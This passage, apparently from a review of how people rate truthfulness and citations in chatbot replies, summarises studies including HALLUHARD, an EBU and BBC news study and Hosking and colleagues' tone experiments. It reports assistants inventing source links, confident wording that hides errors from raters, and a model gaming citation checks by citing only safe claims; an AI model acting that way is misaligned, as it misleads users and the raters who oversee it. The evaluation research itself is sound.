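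Average agreement was 0.756 for rewriting and 0.462 for the original highlighting, measured as the share of pairs of raters who treated a piece of text the same way, with no correction for chance. Up to six raters highlighted each answer, and even a three-three split among six gives 0.4, so 0.462 is very poor. Rewriting also caught more text. On average, all the participants deleted the same 157 pieces of text per answer, while all the original raters highlighted the same 30. Unanimity is easier among four participants than among six raters, which explains some of this gap but probably not all of it.

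Raters who rewrite an answer to correct it can delete true statements, so more deleted text doesn't always mean more errors found. One answer wrongly named *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* as David Sandberg's first film and added that it won the Palme d'Or at Cannes. The participant put in the right film, *Lights Out*, and deleted the sentence about the prize. That sentence was true, since *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* did win the Palme d'Or, but it no longer belonged in the answer. Rewriting is therefore a good way to find out what a corrected answer would look like, but to measure factuality, raters would still need to mark which deleted statements were false.

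### False facts and contradictions in open chat

Casual conversation is less suited to claim counting, since many replies contain no factual claim at all. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, designed ABC-Eval for this setting. Raters read a whole conversation and give each chatbot reply a yes/no label for specific behaviors. Four of the 16 behaviors concern truth or consistency:

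- **Incorrect fact:** the reply invents or misstates encyclopedic or expert knowledge.
- **Commonsense contradiction:** it misunderstands or contradicts common knowledge.
- **Self-contradiction:** it conflicts with something the chatbot said earlier.
- **Partner contradiction:** it conflicts with or misremembers something the user said.

The scheme separates errors about the world from unfaithfulness to the conversation. It doesn't record how much of a reply is wrong, so the museum reply would get the same "incorrect fact" label as a reply with eight false claims.

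In an early pilot by Finch and colleagues, raters handled up to nine labels at a time, and agreement was very low (alpha 0.18). When raters handled one to four related labels at a time, agreement rose to 0.49. Some of the rise came from better-qualified raters, but agreement among raters with a graduate-level education also rose, from 0.39 to 0.50. For the main study, raters had to pass a practice test before labeling any of the 400 conversations between students and four chatbots.

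Finch and colleagues also collected ordinary ratings of the same conversations, including scores from 1 to 5 for qualities such as consistency and informativeness. Raters agreed more closely on most of the behavior labels than on most of these scales. None of the scales measured truth, so the comparison doesn't show how well people would agree on a 1-to-5 score for accuracy. The incorrect-fact label showed a significant difference between all six pairs of chatbots, while the informativeness scale showed one for two pairs when raters scored whole conversations and for four pairs when they scored each reply. Collecting the recommended set of behavior labels took about 15 minutes per conversation, compared with about three minutes for scores for the whole conversation.

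*Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (Finch, Paek and Choi, 2023) measures agreement on 1,634 of these replies, each labeled by two people. The two gave the same answer 95.2% of the time for incorrect facts and 93.1% for self-contradictions. Both behaviors were rare, so raters would have agreed on most replies by chance, and the published figures imply kappas of only about 0.65 and 0.41. Of the replies that at least one rater flagged for incorrect facts, both flagged about half. For self-contradictions, both flagged little more than a quarter.

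Self-contradictions may be harder to judge because a rater has to remember a long conversation and decide which statements can't both be true. In one conversation, the chatbot said it had never heard of the singer Doja Cat. The user recommended her album *Planet Her*, and the chatbot immediately replied that it was amazing and had a distinct sound. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, but it is hard to see how someone could honestly say both.

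## What do ratings show when a chatbot cites its own sources?

Many chatbots now search the web and attach links to what they write. A rater then has to check each claim against a source the chatbot chose, and more can go wrong than with a document the user supplied. The source may not exist, it may not support the claim, or it may support the claim but be wrong.

In the museum example, the leaflet gives the wrong opening year (1974) and the town records give the right one (1976). Suppose a user asks when the museum opened and the chatbot cites a source for its answer.

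| Reply and citation | Does the source exist? | Does it support the claim? | Is the source right? | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1974", citing a museum history that nobody wrote | No | No | Nothing to check | No |
| "1976", citing the same imaginary history | No | No | Nothing to check | Yes |
| "1976", citing the leaflet | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| "1974", citing the leaflet | Yes | Yes | No | No |
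| "1976", citing the town records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The reply "1974" is well attributed because the leaflet supports it, but it is false. The reply "1976" is true no matter how bad its citation is. A source's support guarantees that a claim is true only if the source is right on that point, and a rater needs outside evidence to confirm that it is.

Attribution can also differ from faithfulness to what the chatbot read. If the chatbot finds 1976 in the town records but links to the leaflet, its reply is faithful to a page it retrieved but cites the wrong one. A rater who sees only the reply and the link can't tell this mistake from a guess.

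*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (an alliance of public broadcasters) and the BBC, includes an answer from Microsoft's Copilot to a question about bird flu. Copilot stated that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a real BBC article from 2006. A rater who ignored the date might accept the citation, while a stricter one would object that a 2006 article can't support a claim about what is happening in 2025.

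### Early ratings of support

In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan and colleagues (2022) used two measures to assess replies from Google's conversational model that made claims about the outside world. Groundedness was the share of these replies whose claims authoritative sources could support. Citation accuracy was the share that gave the web addresses of their sources, excluding well-known facts such as that horses have four legs. A reply that gives a correct year without a link is grounded but lowers citation accuracy.

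GopherCite, a model from DeepMind, answered questions with a supporting quotation from a web page. In *Teaching Language Models to Support Answers with Verified Quotes* (2022), Menick and colleagues asked raters whether each answer was "plausible", meaning a sensible response to the question, and whether the quotation "supported" it. Raters judged answers both plausible and supported for 80% of a set of factual search queries and 67% of a set of questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Neither label means that an answer is true. For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and cited evidence about the drink's slogan.

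DeepMind used the same two labels for Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web. In *Improving Alignment of Dialogue Agents via Targeted Human Judgements*, Glaese and colleagues (2022) report that 78% of its answers to factual questions were both plausible and supported.

These ratings don't show whether a poor result comes from missing citations or bad ones. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) separated the two in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*:

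- **Citation recall** is the share of statements worth checking that their citations fully support.
- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

Suppose a reply makes four statements, three of them with one citation each, and two of those citations fully support their statements. Recall is 2/4, or 50%, and precision is 2/3, or 67%. Removing the bad citation would raise precision to 100% without making the reply any easier to verify, so precision alone can mislead.

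Across four search products of the time (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat), citation recall averaged 51.5% and citation precision averaged 74.5%. Raters also scored how fluent and useful the replies seemed, and these scores tended to be higher where the citations were worse. Liu, Zhang and Liang link this to copying, since text copied from a web page is easy to cite accurately but may not answer the question well. The models trained on Wizard of Wikipedia similarly gave replies that were supported but uncooperative. Raters judged the usefulness of the whole reply, so the result doesn't show whether users like the citations themselves.

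### A real paper with the wrong contents

In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) judged separately whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. Their test has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, scientific research and medical guidelines, and 200 on computer code. Half the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30. A second language model played the user and wrote two follow-up questions, so each conversation had three turns.

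Fan and colleagues define hallucination much as Bang and colleagues do. But they tested for it by telling the models to cite a source for each factual claim and checking the citations, rather than using Wikipedia as a stand-in for the training data. Their test therefore measures attribution, so a claim fails if the model learned a fact from one paper and credited it to another, even though that isn't a hallucination under their definition.

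For everything except code, an automatic judge works as follows:

1. It extracts claims that have a citation attached.
2. It searches the web for the cited source, in up to five rounds, and stops early once it has enough evidence.
3. It opens web pages and PDF files in full and selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. It decides whether the reference is sound and whether the source fully supports the claim.

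A claim counts as hallucinated if the cited source does not exist or does not support the claim. In one example, a model described SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper exists, but SimpleQA's questions were meant to have answers that do not change over time, so the claim counts as hallucinated because of its content.

To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions from each of the three subjects and judged five claims per reply, or at most 1,500 claims per subject for each model. The table gives the results for the research questions. The last column is all failures minus reference failures, calculated from the published figures.

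| Model | Web search | Reference fails | Content fails | Either fails | Sound reference, unsupported content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking mode | No | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking mode | Yes | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% | 46.2% |

Web search nearly eliminated reference failures for both models. Content failures fell too, partly because the judge's instructions for legal claims also fail a claim on content if its reference is bad. The instructions for the other subjects are similar. So when a model stops citing papers that don't exist, its content score improves even if it describes real sources no more accurately.

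For GPT-5.2, this seems to account for nearly all of the improvement. With or without web search, a little under half of its claims had a sound reference that didn't support them. For Opus 4.5, that share halved with web search. Fan and colleagues suggest that the models' choice of sources explains the difference. Claude cited more encyclopedic pages and GPT more research papers, and the models could not open PDF files directly from the search results. Opus may therefore have done better because it cited pages it could read, which doesn't show that it would represent a research paper more accurately.

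Web search did not always lower the failure rate. On legal questions, the overall rate fell from 44.8% to 33.0% for Opus but rose from 33.5% to 35.6% for GPT-5.2. On code questions, it rose from 25.7% to 29.0% for Opus but fell from 32.2% to 15.8% for GPT-5.2. Averaged over the four subjects, the rates with search were 30.2% for Opus and 38.2% for GPT-5.2. Those averages mix two kinds of measurement. The code questions have no citations to check, so the judge looks for software packages and functions that don't exist, and one is enough to fail the whole reply. The models are about a year old, so these rates don't describe the latest ones.

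A claim can fail the test because the cited paper omits it, because the paper supports only part of it or because the reference is faulty, and the claim may be true in all three cases. The test therefore doesn't show that Opus gave "incorrect information in nearly a third of all cases", as The Decoder's news article *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports. The share of false claims could be well below 30%, but nobody rated whether the claims were true.

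It could also be higher, because the judge doesn't check whether the source is right. A reply that accurately describes a court ruling passes even if a later court has overturned it. The judge also skips claims with no citation, so a model could improve its rate by citing sources only for its safest claims. In Liu, Zhang and Liang's terms, the test is closer to citation precision than to citation recall.

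### What the two raters disagreed about

Fan and colleagues checked the judge by having two postgraduate students extract and rate the claims in 10 replies to research questions. The work took about ten hours for roughly 120 claims, because the students had to understand the cited papers first. They agreed on 93.5% of the verdicts about references and 92.5% of those about content. These figures are not corrected for chance, and the sample is small.

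Some disagreements about references were oversights, as when one student missed a wrong detail. Most came from vague citations that gave only an author and a year. One student would accept a plausible match, while the other would reject the reference because that paper didn't really deal with the topic. In those cases both agreed that the content was unsupported, so they disagreed only about which part of the citation had failed.

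In the main dispute about content, one student wanted the claim's specific terms to appear in the source, while the other accepted a claim if the source clearly expressed the same idea. Google's raters and researchers had disagreed in a similar way over how much to infer from a surname. Stricter raters will give lower ratings to a model that paraphrases freely, even if its paraphrases are accurate.

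The automatic judge matched the students' agreed verdicts on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content. Some of its mistakes show how strict the categories are. It rejected a reference to a real article for giving the pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645, though a student accepted it. Another reply cited a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck for the idea that struggle helps people learn, and added sample questions for a physics class. The judge rejected the content because the questions weren't in the book, but the students and a rival automatic judge accepted them as illustrations.

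A "reference failure" can therefore be an invented source, a real source with a wrong detail, or a source that the judge couldn't find. In a separate check of 100 legal claims, a person who saw the judge's verdicts agreed with 94% of those on references and 86% of those on content. When the person disagreed about a reference, it was usually because the search had not returned enough evidence. For example, the judge failed a reference to a real appeals court decision because it could not confirm the volume and page numbers. Seeing the verdicts first may have made the person more likely to agree with them.

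### Why errors rose over three turns

Failure rates rose from turn to turn on legal, research and medical questions, and fell on code. Fan and colleagues think the models build on their own earlier mistakes, since each reply is based on the whole conversation so far. As evidence, they counted how many incorrect references from the first turn reappeared in later turns. On research questions, the share ranged from 3.7% for DeepSeek-Reasoner to 20.5% for GPT-5.2 without thinking mode. For Opus 4.5 it was 3.9% (10 out of 256).

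That evidence is thin for most of the models, though an early error could mislead a model even if the same reference doesn't reappear. The follow-up questions may also have been harder. The model playing the user had instructions to ask something specific, and a specific question about law or medicine may need details that models lack. Fan and colleagues similarly explain the opposite trend in code, where conversations moved from broad requests ("build X") to small repairs that left less room for invention.

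As with the snowballing errors in DiaHalu, only correcting the early mistakes would distinguish between these explanations. Zhao and colleagues planted errors in biographies and found that they did little harm to the rest of the text, which is a reason to doubt that early mistakes cause later ones.

In another experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about invented papers and artworks and others about real but little-known ones. The models more often declined to answer about the invented items and more often made up answers about the obscure ones. They suspect that a few traces of an obscure paper in the training data are enough to encourage a model to guess. A chatbot's citation to a little-read paper may therefore deserve suspicion even if the paper exists.

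### Journalists rate the news

In the EBU and BBC study, professional journalists judged accuracy and sourcing as separate questions. Twenty-two public broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions about the news, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The questions came from real searches and were not chosen to provoke mistakes. Each prompt began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible.

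The broadcasters collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025, and 271 journalists rated them without knowing which assistant had written which. The two questions that matter most here were:

- **Accuracy:** "How factually accurate is this response?"
- **Sourcing:** "Are the claims in the response supported by the source the assistant provides?"

Journalists rated each answer on sourcing, accuracy, context, editorializing and whether it distinguished opinion from fact. For each criterion, they could choose no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". An issue was significant if it materially affected that aspect of the answer. Of 2,709 answers, 31% had significant sourcing issues, 20% had significant accuracy issues, and 45% had a significant issue on at least one of the five criteria.

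| Assistant | Significant sourcing issues | Significant issues of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 76% |
| ChatGPT | 24% | 36% |
| Copilot | 15% | 37% |
| Perplexity | 15% | 30% |

Between 18% and 22% of each assistant's answers had significant accuracy issues. By this measure, Gemini was about as accurate as the others, although its answers had significant sourcing issues at least three times as often. Even if every inaccurate Gemini answer was also poorly sourced, at least half of its answers must have had a significant sourcing issue but no significant accuracy issue. The sourcing scores were therefore a poor guide to how the assistants ranked on accuracy.

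The two scores overlap, though, because the 20% for accuracy includes answers that misquoted their sources, which is a failure of faithfulness. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotes, 12% (about 126) had significant issues with those quotes. If quote issues were not counted, the accuracy figure would be between 15% and 20%, depending on how many of those answers also had other serious errors.

Journalists used a single sourcing score for sources that didn't support the claim, answers with no sources, and vague or false statements about where information came from. Gemini provided no direct link in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it made sourcing claims that were wrong or impossible to verify, compared with at most 4% for any other assistant. In an answer about the Los Angeles fires, it repeatedly credited the Canadian broadcaster CBC, but none of its five links led to CBC.

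The EBU and BBC suggest that the prompt's request for a broadcaster's material may have led Gemini to name the broadcaster without using its material. If so, Gemini still failed to do what the user wanted, but the 72% may overstate how often it would name a false source for someone who asked the question without that request.

Whether a missing citation counts against a chatbot depends on the rating rules. In another answer, about whether Türkiye is in the EU, Gemini gave no link and said the fact was too widely known to need one. The study treats this as a poor excuse, but LaMDA's measure of citation accuracy left out well-known facts, so the missing link might not have counted under that measure.

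### Where the citations broke down

Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all invented credible-looking links, some of them to pages on the broadcasters' own sites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers would think it had quietly removed an article. The EBU's press release about the study (2025) lists "hallucinated details" under accuracy, whereas an invented link belongs under sourcing. Fan and colleagues would call both hallucinations if the details carried a citation.

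Other links led to real pages that didn't contain the claim. ChatGPT gave detailed figures for China's exports, but neither of its sources had many of them. The Swiss journalist who checked the answer found it nearly impossible to verify the figures. Poor sourcing can therefore lead a rater to answer "don't know" about accuracy.

Sometimes the source was correct but the assistant misstated it. Gemini stated that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items". According to the White House page it cited, the tariffs were a punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. The answer was both inaccurate and unsupported by its source, and a user could have found the error by opening the link.

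A link is less help when the page contains the claim but is unsuitable as evidence. In an answer about why people hate Tesla, Perplexity repeated a satirical column's line about how arriving in a Tesla at a left-wing family dinner could provoke hostility, without mentioning that the column was satire. A rater who only checked the words against the page would have passed it. The journalists flagged it because they considered what kind of text the source was, which a strict test of support doesn't require.

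Old articles caused similar problems, as with the vaccine trial in Oxford. Excluding sourcing issues, significant issues were most common in answers to questions such as whether Trump was starting a trade war (48% of answers) and how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake (47%). Only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had such issues. Accurate news sources often go out of date, so a rater has to check whether the source is still right as well as whether it was right when written.

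### How far the news figures can be trusted

The BBC had run a smaller study on answers from December 2024, so its own ratings can be roughly compared across the two rounds. The share of answers with a significant issue of any kind fell from 51% to 37%. The share with significant accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%, but with 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, that drop could be due to chance. The second round also had fewer questions about fast-moving stories because the broadcasters had to agree on the questions further in advance. Some of the improvement may therefore come from easier questions.

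Gemini's rate of significant sourcing issues stayed at about 47% in the BBC's ratings, far below its 72% across all the broadcasters. Language may partly explain the gap, since the assistants provided direct links more consistently in English. A single sourcing rate for an assistant can therefore hide large differences between its users.

The journalists had relevant expertise, but their employers had a stake in the result. The report calls for publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their work, and many of the ratings concerned answers that used or misused the rater's own outlet. Hiding the assistants' names keeps raters from favoring one by name, but they could still be strict with all four.

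The 31% for sourcing also isn't comparable to the roughly 30% that Fan and colleagues found for Opus 4.5. The 31% is the share of whole answers with a serious sourcing problem, while the 30% is mostly the share of individual claims that failed a strict check. If one of an answer's ten cited claims is slightly overstated, a journalist might find no significant issue, but the judge would count that claim as hallucinated.

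The companies have updated the assistants since mid-2025, and the EBU and BBC would like larger, more regular evaluations, but these would take a lot of work. The journalists said that checking a single answer could take several hours, partly because poor sourcing made the evidence hard to find.

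## Can raters keep the properties apart?

The journalists in the EBU and BBC study scored sourcing and accuracy separately, and Gemini did much worse on sourcing than on accuracy. But even when the questions are separate, a rater who finds a reply irritating or impressive may let that impression affect every answer, including whether the reply is true.

### Ten kinds of error

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, compared two groups of crowdworkers. One group checked 900 replies for ten kinds of error, answering yes or no for each. The other only scored overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Seven of the ten error types were harmful content, poor fluency, acting like a person, repetition, refusal, wrong formatting and irrelevance. The other three concerned truth and consistency:

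- **Factuality:** the reply is factually incorrect, "regardless of what the request said".
- **Inconsistency:** the reply misrepresents or changes information in the request. This is a faithfulness check with the request as the source.
- **Contradiction:** the reply conflicts with itself.

The requests were for a summary of a news article, a product description based on a specification, or instructions for a task such as making sloe gin. Four language models wrote most of the replies, and the rest were human-written texts from the same datasets.

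Agreement between raters, measured by Gwet's AC1 on a subset of the replies, ranged from 0.64 for factuality to 0.94 for refusal. A refusal is easy to see, but raters may have to look something up to find a factual error. Even 0.64 may overstate agreement, because AC1 can be high when raters rarely flag the same reply.

The instructions told raters to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the pay left little time for it. Raters who looked for errors earned £0.60 per pair of replies, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair probably took less than three minutes. In that time they had to read the request, sometimes a whole news article, and check both replies for every type of error.

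### A correct answer to the wrong question

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether raters could judge each type of error independently. The test used "distractors", replies that a model had written for some other request:

1. Take a request and a model's reply to it.
2. Add a reply that the same model wrote to a different request.
3. Show raters both replies under the first request.
4. Compare how often they report each type of error in the two replies.

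Suppose someone asks for a sloe gin recipe and the distractor correctly explains how to clean a kettle. The distractor should lose marks for relevance but not for factuality. The instructions told raters that correct but irrelevant information was still fine for factuality and contradiction.

Raters scored the distractor below the other reply more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. They reported more irrelevance and inconsistency in the distractors, as they should have, and did not report more repetition, refusal or formatting errors. But they also reported more factual errors and contradictions. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters quickly formed a bad opinion of the reply and then expected to find other faults in it. Psychologists call this spread of one impression across several ratings a halo effect.

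The extra factual errors have another possible explanation. A description that begins "It holds two litres" may be true of a kettle, but under a request about a lamp it reads as a false claim about the lamp. A careful rater could mark it as false without letting a general impression influence the rating. This can't explain the extra reported contradictions, because placing a reply under the wrong request doesn't make it contradict itself. The rise in reported contradictions is therefore better evidence of a halo effect.

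### How a confident tone hides errors

Raters might overlook errors in a reply that makes a good impression, just as a bad impression leads them to suspect errors. To test this, Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions that changed their tone. One asked for replies written "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and another for replies written "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Two more asked for simple or complex language, and a baseline had no added instruction. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated the 1,500 replies for errors, overall quality and tone. The tone ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked.

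The instructions could also have changed how many errors the models made. To estimate the true rates, the three authors labeled 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Models refused 24% of requests when told to be cautious, compared with 3.5% at baseline, so the table leaves out refusals.

| Tone | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, authors | Inconsistency, crowdworkers | Inconsistency, authors |
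|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No added instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

As replies became more assertive, crowdworkers reported fewer errors, but the authors found more. If the authors' samples were typical and every factual error the crowdworkers reported was real, the crowdworkers caught about 57% of the factual errors in cautious replies, 21% in baseline replies and only 9% in assertive replies. A developer who relied on the crowdworkers would conclude that instructing the models to be assertive had made them more accurate.

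However, the authors' samples were small. Their percentages for factual errors match 6 errors in 48 cautious replies, 12 in 59 baseline replies and 14 in 57 assertive ones. These errors are too few to be sure that assertive replies contained more of them, though the crowdworkers clearly missed many. Cautious replies also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, so they had fewer chances to be wrong. The authors knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

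Some of the gap may come from how the researchers combined the crowdworkers' answers. They used the most common answer for each reply, so if only one rater looked up a false claim, the error was left out of the results. Niwa and colleagues' rule, under which a single "refuted" verdict can decide the label, would have recorded some of these errors.

But crowdworkers also missed errors that took no research to spot. The authors found repetition in 10.5% of the assertive replies, while the crowdworkers reported it in 1.2%. Confident writing seems to have made them read less critically in general, not just look fewer things up. Complex language had less effect on judgments of truth. Crowdworkers reported factual errors in 4.4% of the complex replies and 5.1% of the simple ones.

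### The same words with more or less confidence

The hidden instructions changed the content of the replies as well as the tone. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) separated tone from content by editing only the words that express certainty, such as "might" and "perhaps" in a hedged version and "definitely" and "without doubt" in a confident one.

Each of 800 crowdworkers saw one image with a short moral scenario, a model's verdict on whether the behavior was acceptable, and the model's reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound, and some had an error that the researchers had planted: an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail. The workers said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

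| Tone | Workers who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

The confident tone reduced the number of reported errors but barely changed agreement or trust. This supports the earlier finding, though the effect was smaller and the task involved moral judgment rather than factual questions.

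Park and colleagues describe this as a drop in error detection, but the percentages in the table appear to include texts with sound reasoning. Workers reported errors in 39.4% of the texts with omissions, 69.0% of those with contradictions and 66.3% of those with invented details, an average of about 58%. All three figures in the table are well below that, presumably because workers reported errors in only 15.5% of the sound texts. A confident tone may therefore have made workers less willing to report errors, real or not, rather than worse at telling good reasoning from bad. Either way, a model that sounds more certain will seem to make fewer mistakes.

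### What goes into an overall score

Hosking and colleagues also examined how much each type of error affected the overall quality scores. They fitted a model of the form

predicted quality = *b* − (*w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + … + *w*₁₀*e*₁₀)

where *b* is the predicted score of a reply with no errors, *e* is 1 if raters reported that type of error and 0 if they didn't, and *w* is the number of points it costs. The method, called Lasso regression, pulls the weights toward zero and drops error types that add little to the prediction.

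Six of the ten error types kept some weight. Refusal had the largest, while factuality and inconsistency had much smaller ones. The four types with no weight each occurred in less than 1% of replies. Lasso is especially likely to drop rare errors, so their zero weights don't mean that people tolerate harmful replies. Rarity doesn't explain the low weight for factuality, because crowdworkers reported factual errors in about 6% of replies and refusals in about 2%.

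The people who scored quality may have noticed false claims and not minded much, or they may have missed them. The tone experiment suggests that they missed many. The regression also relied on the crowdworkers' error labels, so a false claim that nobody caught counted as no error. The regression therefore doesn't show how much people would have lowered their scores if they had known which claims were false.

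Quality scores correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). Assertive replies may have deserved some of their higher scores, because the authors judged 14.6% of the cautious replies irrelevant or partly irrelevant, compared with 5.3% of the assertive ones. Good replies may also sound more confident.

Llama 2 13B sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. Its developers had trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for replies that people tend to rate highly. Hosking and colleagues see this as preliminary evidence that such training can increase assertiveness more than quality, but the models differed in other ways too. Command 52B sounded less assertive for its quality, so a good reply doesn't have to sound certain.

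All these models date from 2023 or earlier, and the tasks were summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers. The weights and error rates could be quite different in free conversation, where a reply may contain only one factual claim among several friendly remarks.

### Ratings that rise and fall together

In larger datasets, ratings of correctness and overall quality are often closely linked. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are used to train reward models, which score replies in place of people. Raters score each reply from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, which serves as the overall quality rating, and for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer* (2023) introduced the first dataset, and *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) compared it with its successor.

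| Correlation with helpfulness | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

"Correctness" in HelpSteer2 covers more than truth. Under its guidelines, raters should also consider whether the reply includes everything the user asked for, and should give a score of 0 to a reply that doesn't attempt the task. In Hosking and colleagues' scheme, much of this would count as refusal or irrelevance. The correlation of 0.94 may therefore come largely from completeness, which would reconcile it with the small weight that factuality had in the regression. Raters also had separate boxes to tick for incorrect, irrelevant and missing information, which would help to separate these properties, but the published correlation uses the combined score.

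Wang and colleagues suggest that correctness mattered more in HelpSteer2 because nearly all the replies were coherent, averaging 3.64 out of 4. Their quality control may also have contributed. Agreement on correctness, measured by a weighted kappa that penalizes large disagreements more, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 as they clarified the guidelines and removed unreliable ratings. They excluded about half of all annotations and dropped replies whose helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. This may have removed some of the replies that were true but unhelpful, or helpful but partly false, if raters found those hardest to agree on.

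A high correlation doesn't prove a halo effect either. In student essays, good organization and good grammar often go together because some students write better than others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports correlations of 0.54 to 0.74 between the scores that trained human raters gave for different qualities of the same essays. To look for a halo effect, the researchers used a statistical model to predict the scores and measured the correlation that remained, which was between 0.00 and 0.07 for raters of one set of essays. But when they fitted the model to human and automatic scores together, the human raters' figures rose to between 0.36 and 0.59. Estimates of the halo effect therefore depend heavily on the method and can't be compared across studies that use different methods.

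Later HelpSteer datasets put more emphasis on a single judgment. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters first scored two replies on the five properties and then chose the better one. The strength of their preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. A reward model trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0 on RewardBench, a test of picking the better reply, while one trained on all five properties scored 92.4. The other four ratings therefore didn't help on RewardBench, but that test doesn't measure how well a model finds false claims in otherwise good replies.

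Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected only a preference and a one- or two-sentence reason for each of about 40,000 pairs of replies. They encouraged raters to check claims online, and agreement between raters was 0.89 (weighted kappa) after outlying ratings were removed. Unlike the preference alone, the written reasons may show why a rater preferred one reply.

### Would separate raters help?

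Telling people to judge each property separately isn't enough, since Hosking and colleagues' instructions already did that. An alternative is to ask each person about only one property.

Ito and Kashima (2024) tested whether raters can keep criteria apart in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, using 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles written by crowdworkers. Other workers rated the texts for coherence, organization, writing style, readability and overall quality, either in separate tasks or all at once. A text's five scores were closer together when workers rated all the criteria at once, which is consistent with a halo effect.

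The separation was imperfect because many workers did several of the tasks. Even someone who rates only readability can be influenced by a general impression of the text. None of the criteria concerned truth, so the experiment supports separate raters in principle but doesn't show how much they would improve factuality ratings. Separate tasks also cost twice as much, at $0.02 per criterion, or $0.10 for all five, compared with $0.05 for rating all five together.

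Separate raters also need to work independently. The raters who judged correctness for Ma and colleagues could see the faithfulness label, and a label of "unfaithful" may lead a rater to expect a false claim. Hiding the label until the rater has judged correctness would avoid this.

### Giving raters the evidence

Giving crowdworkers the evidence makes sense, because they are unlikely to do much research in three minutes, but Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that it isn't enough. When raters checked for inconsistency, they already had the source, because it was the request. They still reported inconsistencies in only 2.6% of assertive replies, while Hosking and colleagues found them in 19.3%.

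Raters may therefore need to show that they have used the evidence, for instance by marking the sentence that supports or refutes each claim. This would also make it harder to save time by reporting no errors. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people who checked machine-made labels tended slightly to report too few errors, which reduced their workload. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference, which is a reason to doubt that pay alone would fix the problem. Hosking and colleagues do, however, suggest using trained raters with incentives.

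### Smaller claims in plainer words

Splitting a reply into claims reduces the influence of the whole text on raters, and could also remove its tone. "The museum undoubtedly opened in 1974" becomes "The museum opened in 1974", which a rater can check without seeing the confident wording. But this rewriting removes useful hedges too, so a wrong date given as "maybe 1981" becomes a plain error unless the study records expressed confidence separately.

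Evidence from automatic judges suggests that small claims help keep the properties apart. Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, compared two groups of texts. In one group, human scores for the property being judged were close to the scores for other properties, and in the other they were further apart. A judge influenced by the other properties should do worse on the second group.

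When models acted as general-purpose judges of faithfulness in news summaries, the correlation between their scores and human scores differed between the groups by 0.12 to 0.22, depending on the model. When the same models used FActScore's method of checking small claims against the article, the difference was only 0.05 to 0.06 and was not statistically significant. Explicit instructions to ignore other properties did not consistently help. Human raters may respond differently, but these results are a good reason to try claim-by-claim rating with people too.

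Rating each sentence separately may not be enough to catch unsupported claims. Zhang and colleagues, who found that a "faithful" label on a summary often means "mostly faithful", saw the same pattern within sentences. Human labels for whole sentences matched the average of a language model's labels for smaller claims better than they matched the strict rule that every claim must be supported. A person who reviewed some of the sentences that raters had called faithful found unsupported claims in them.

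### Asking questions in stages

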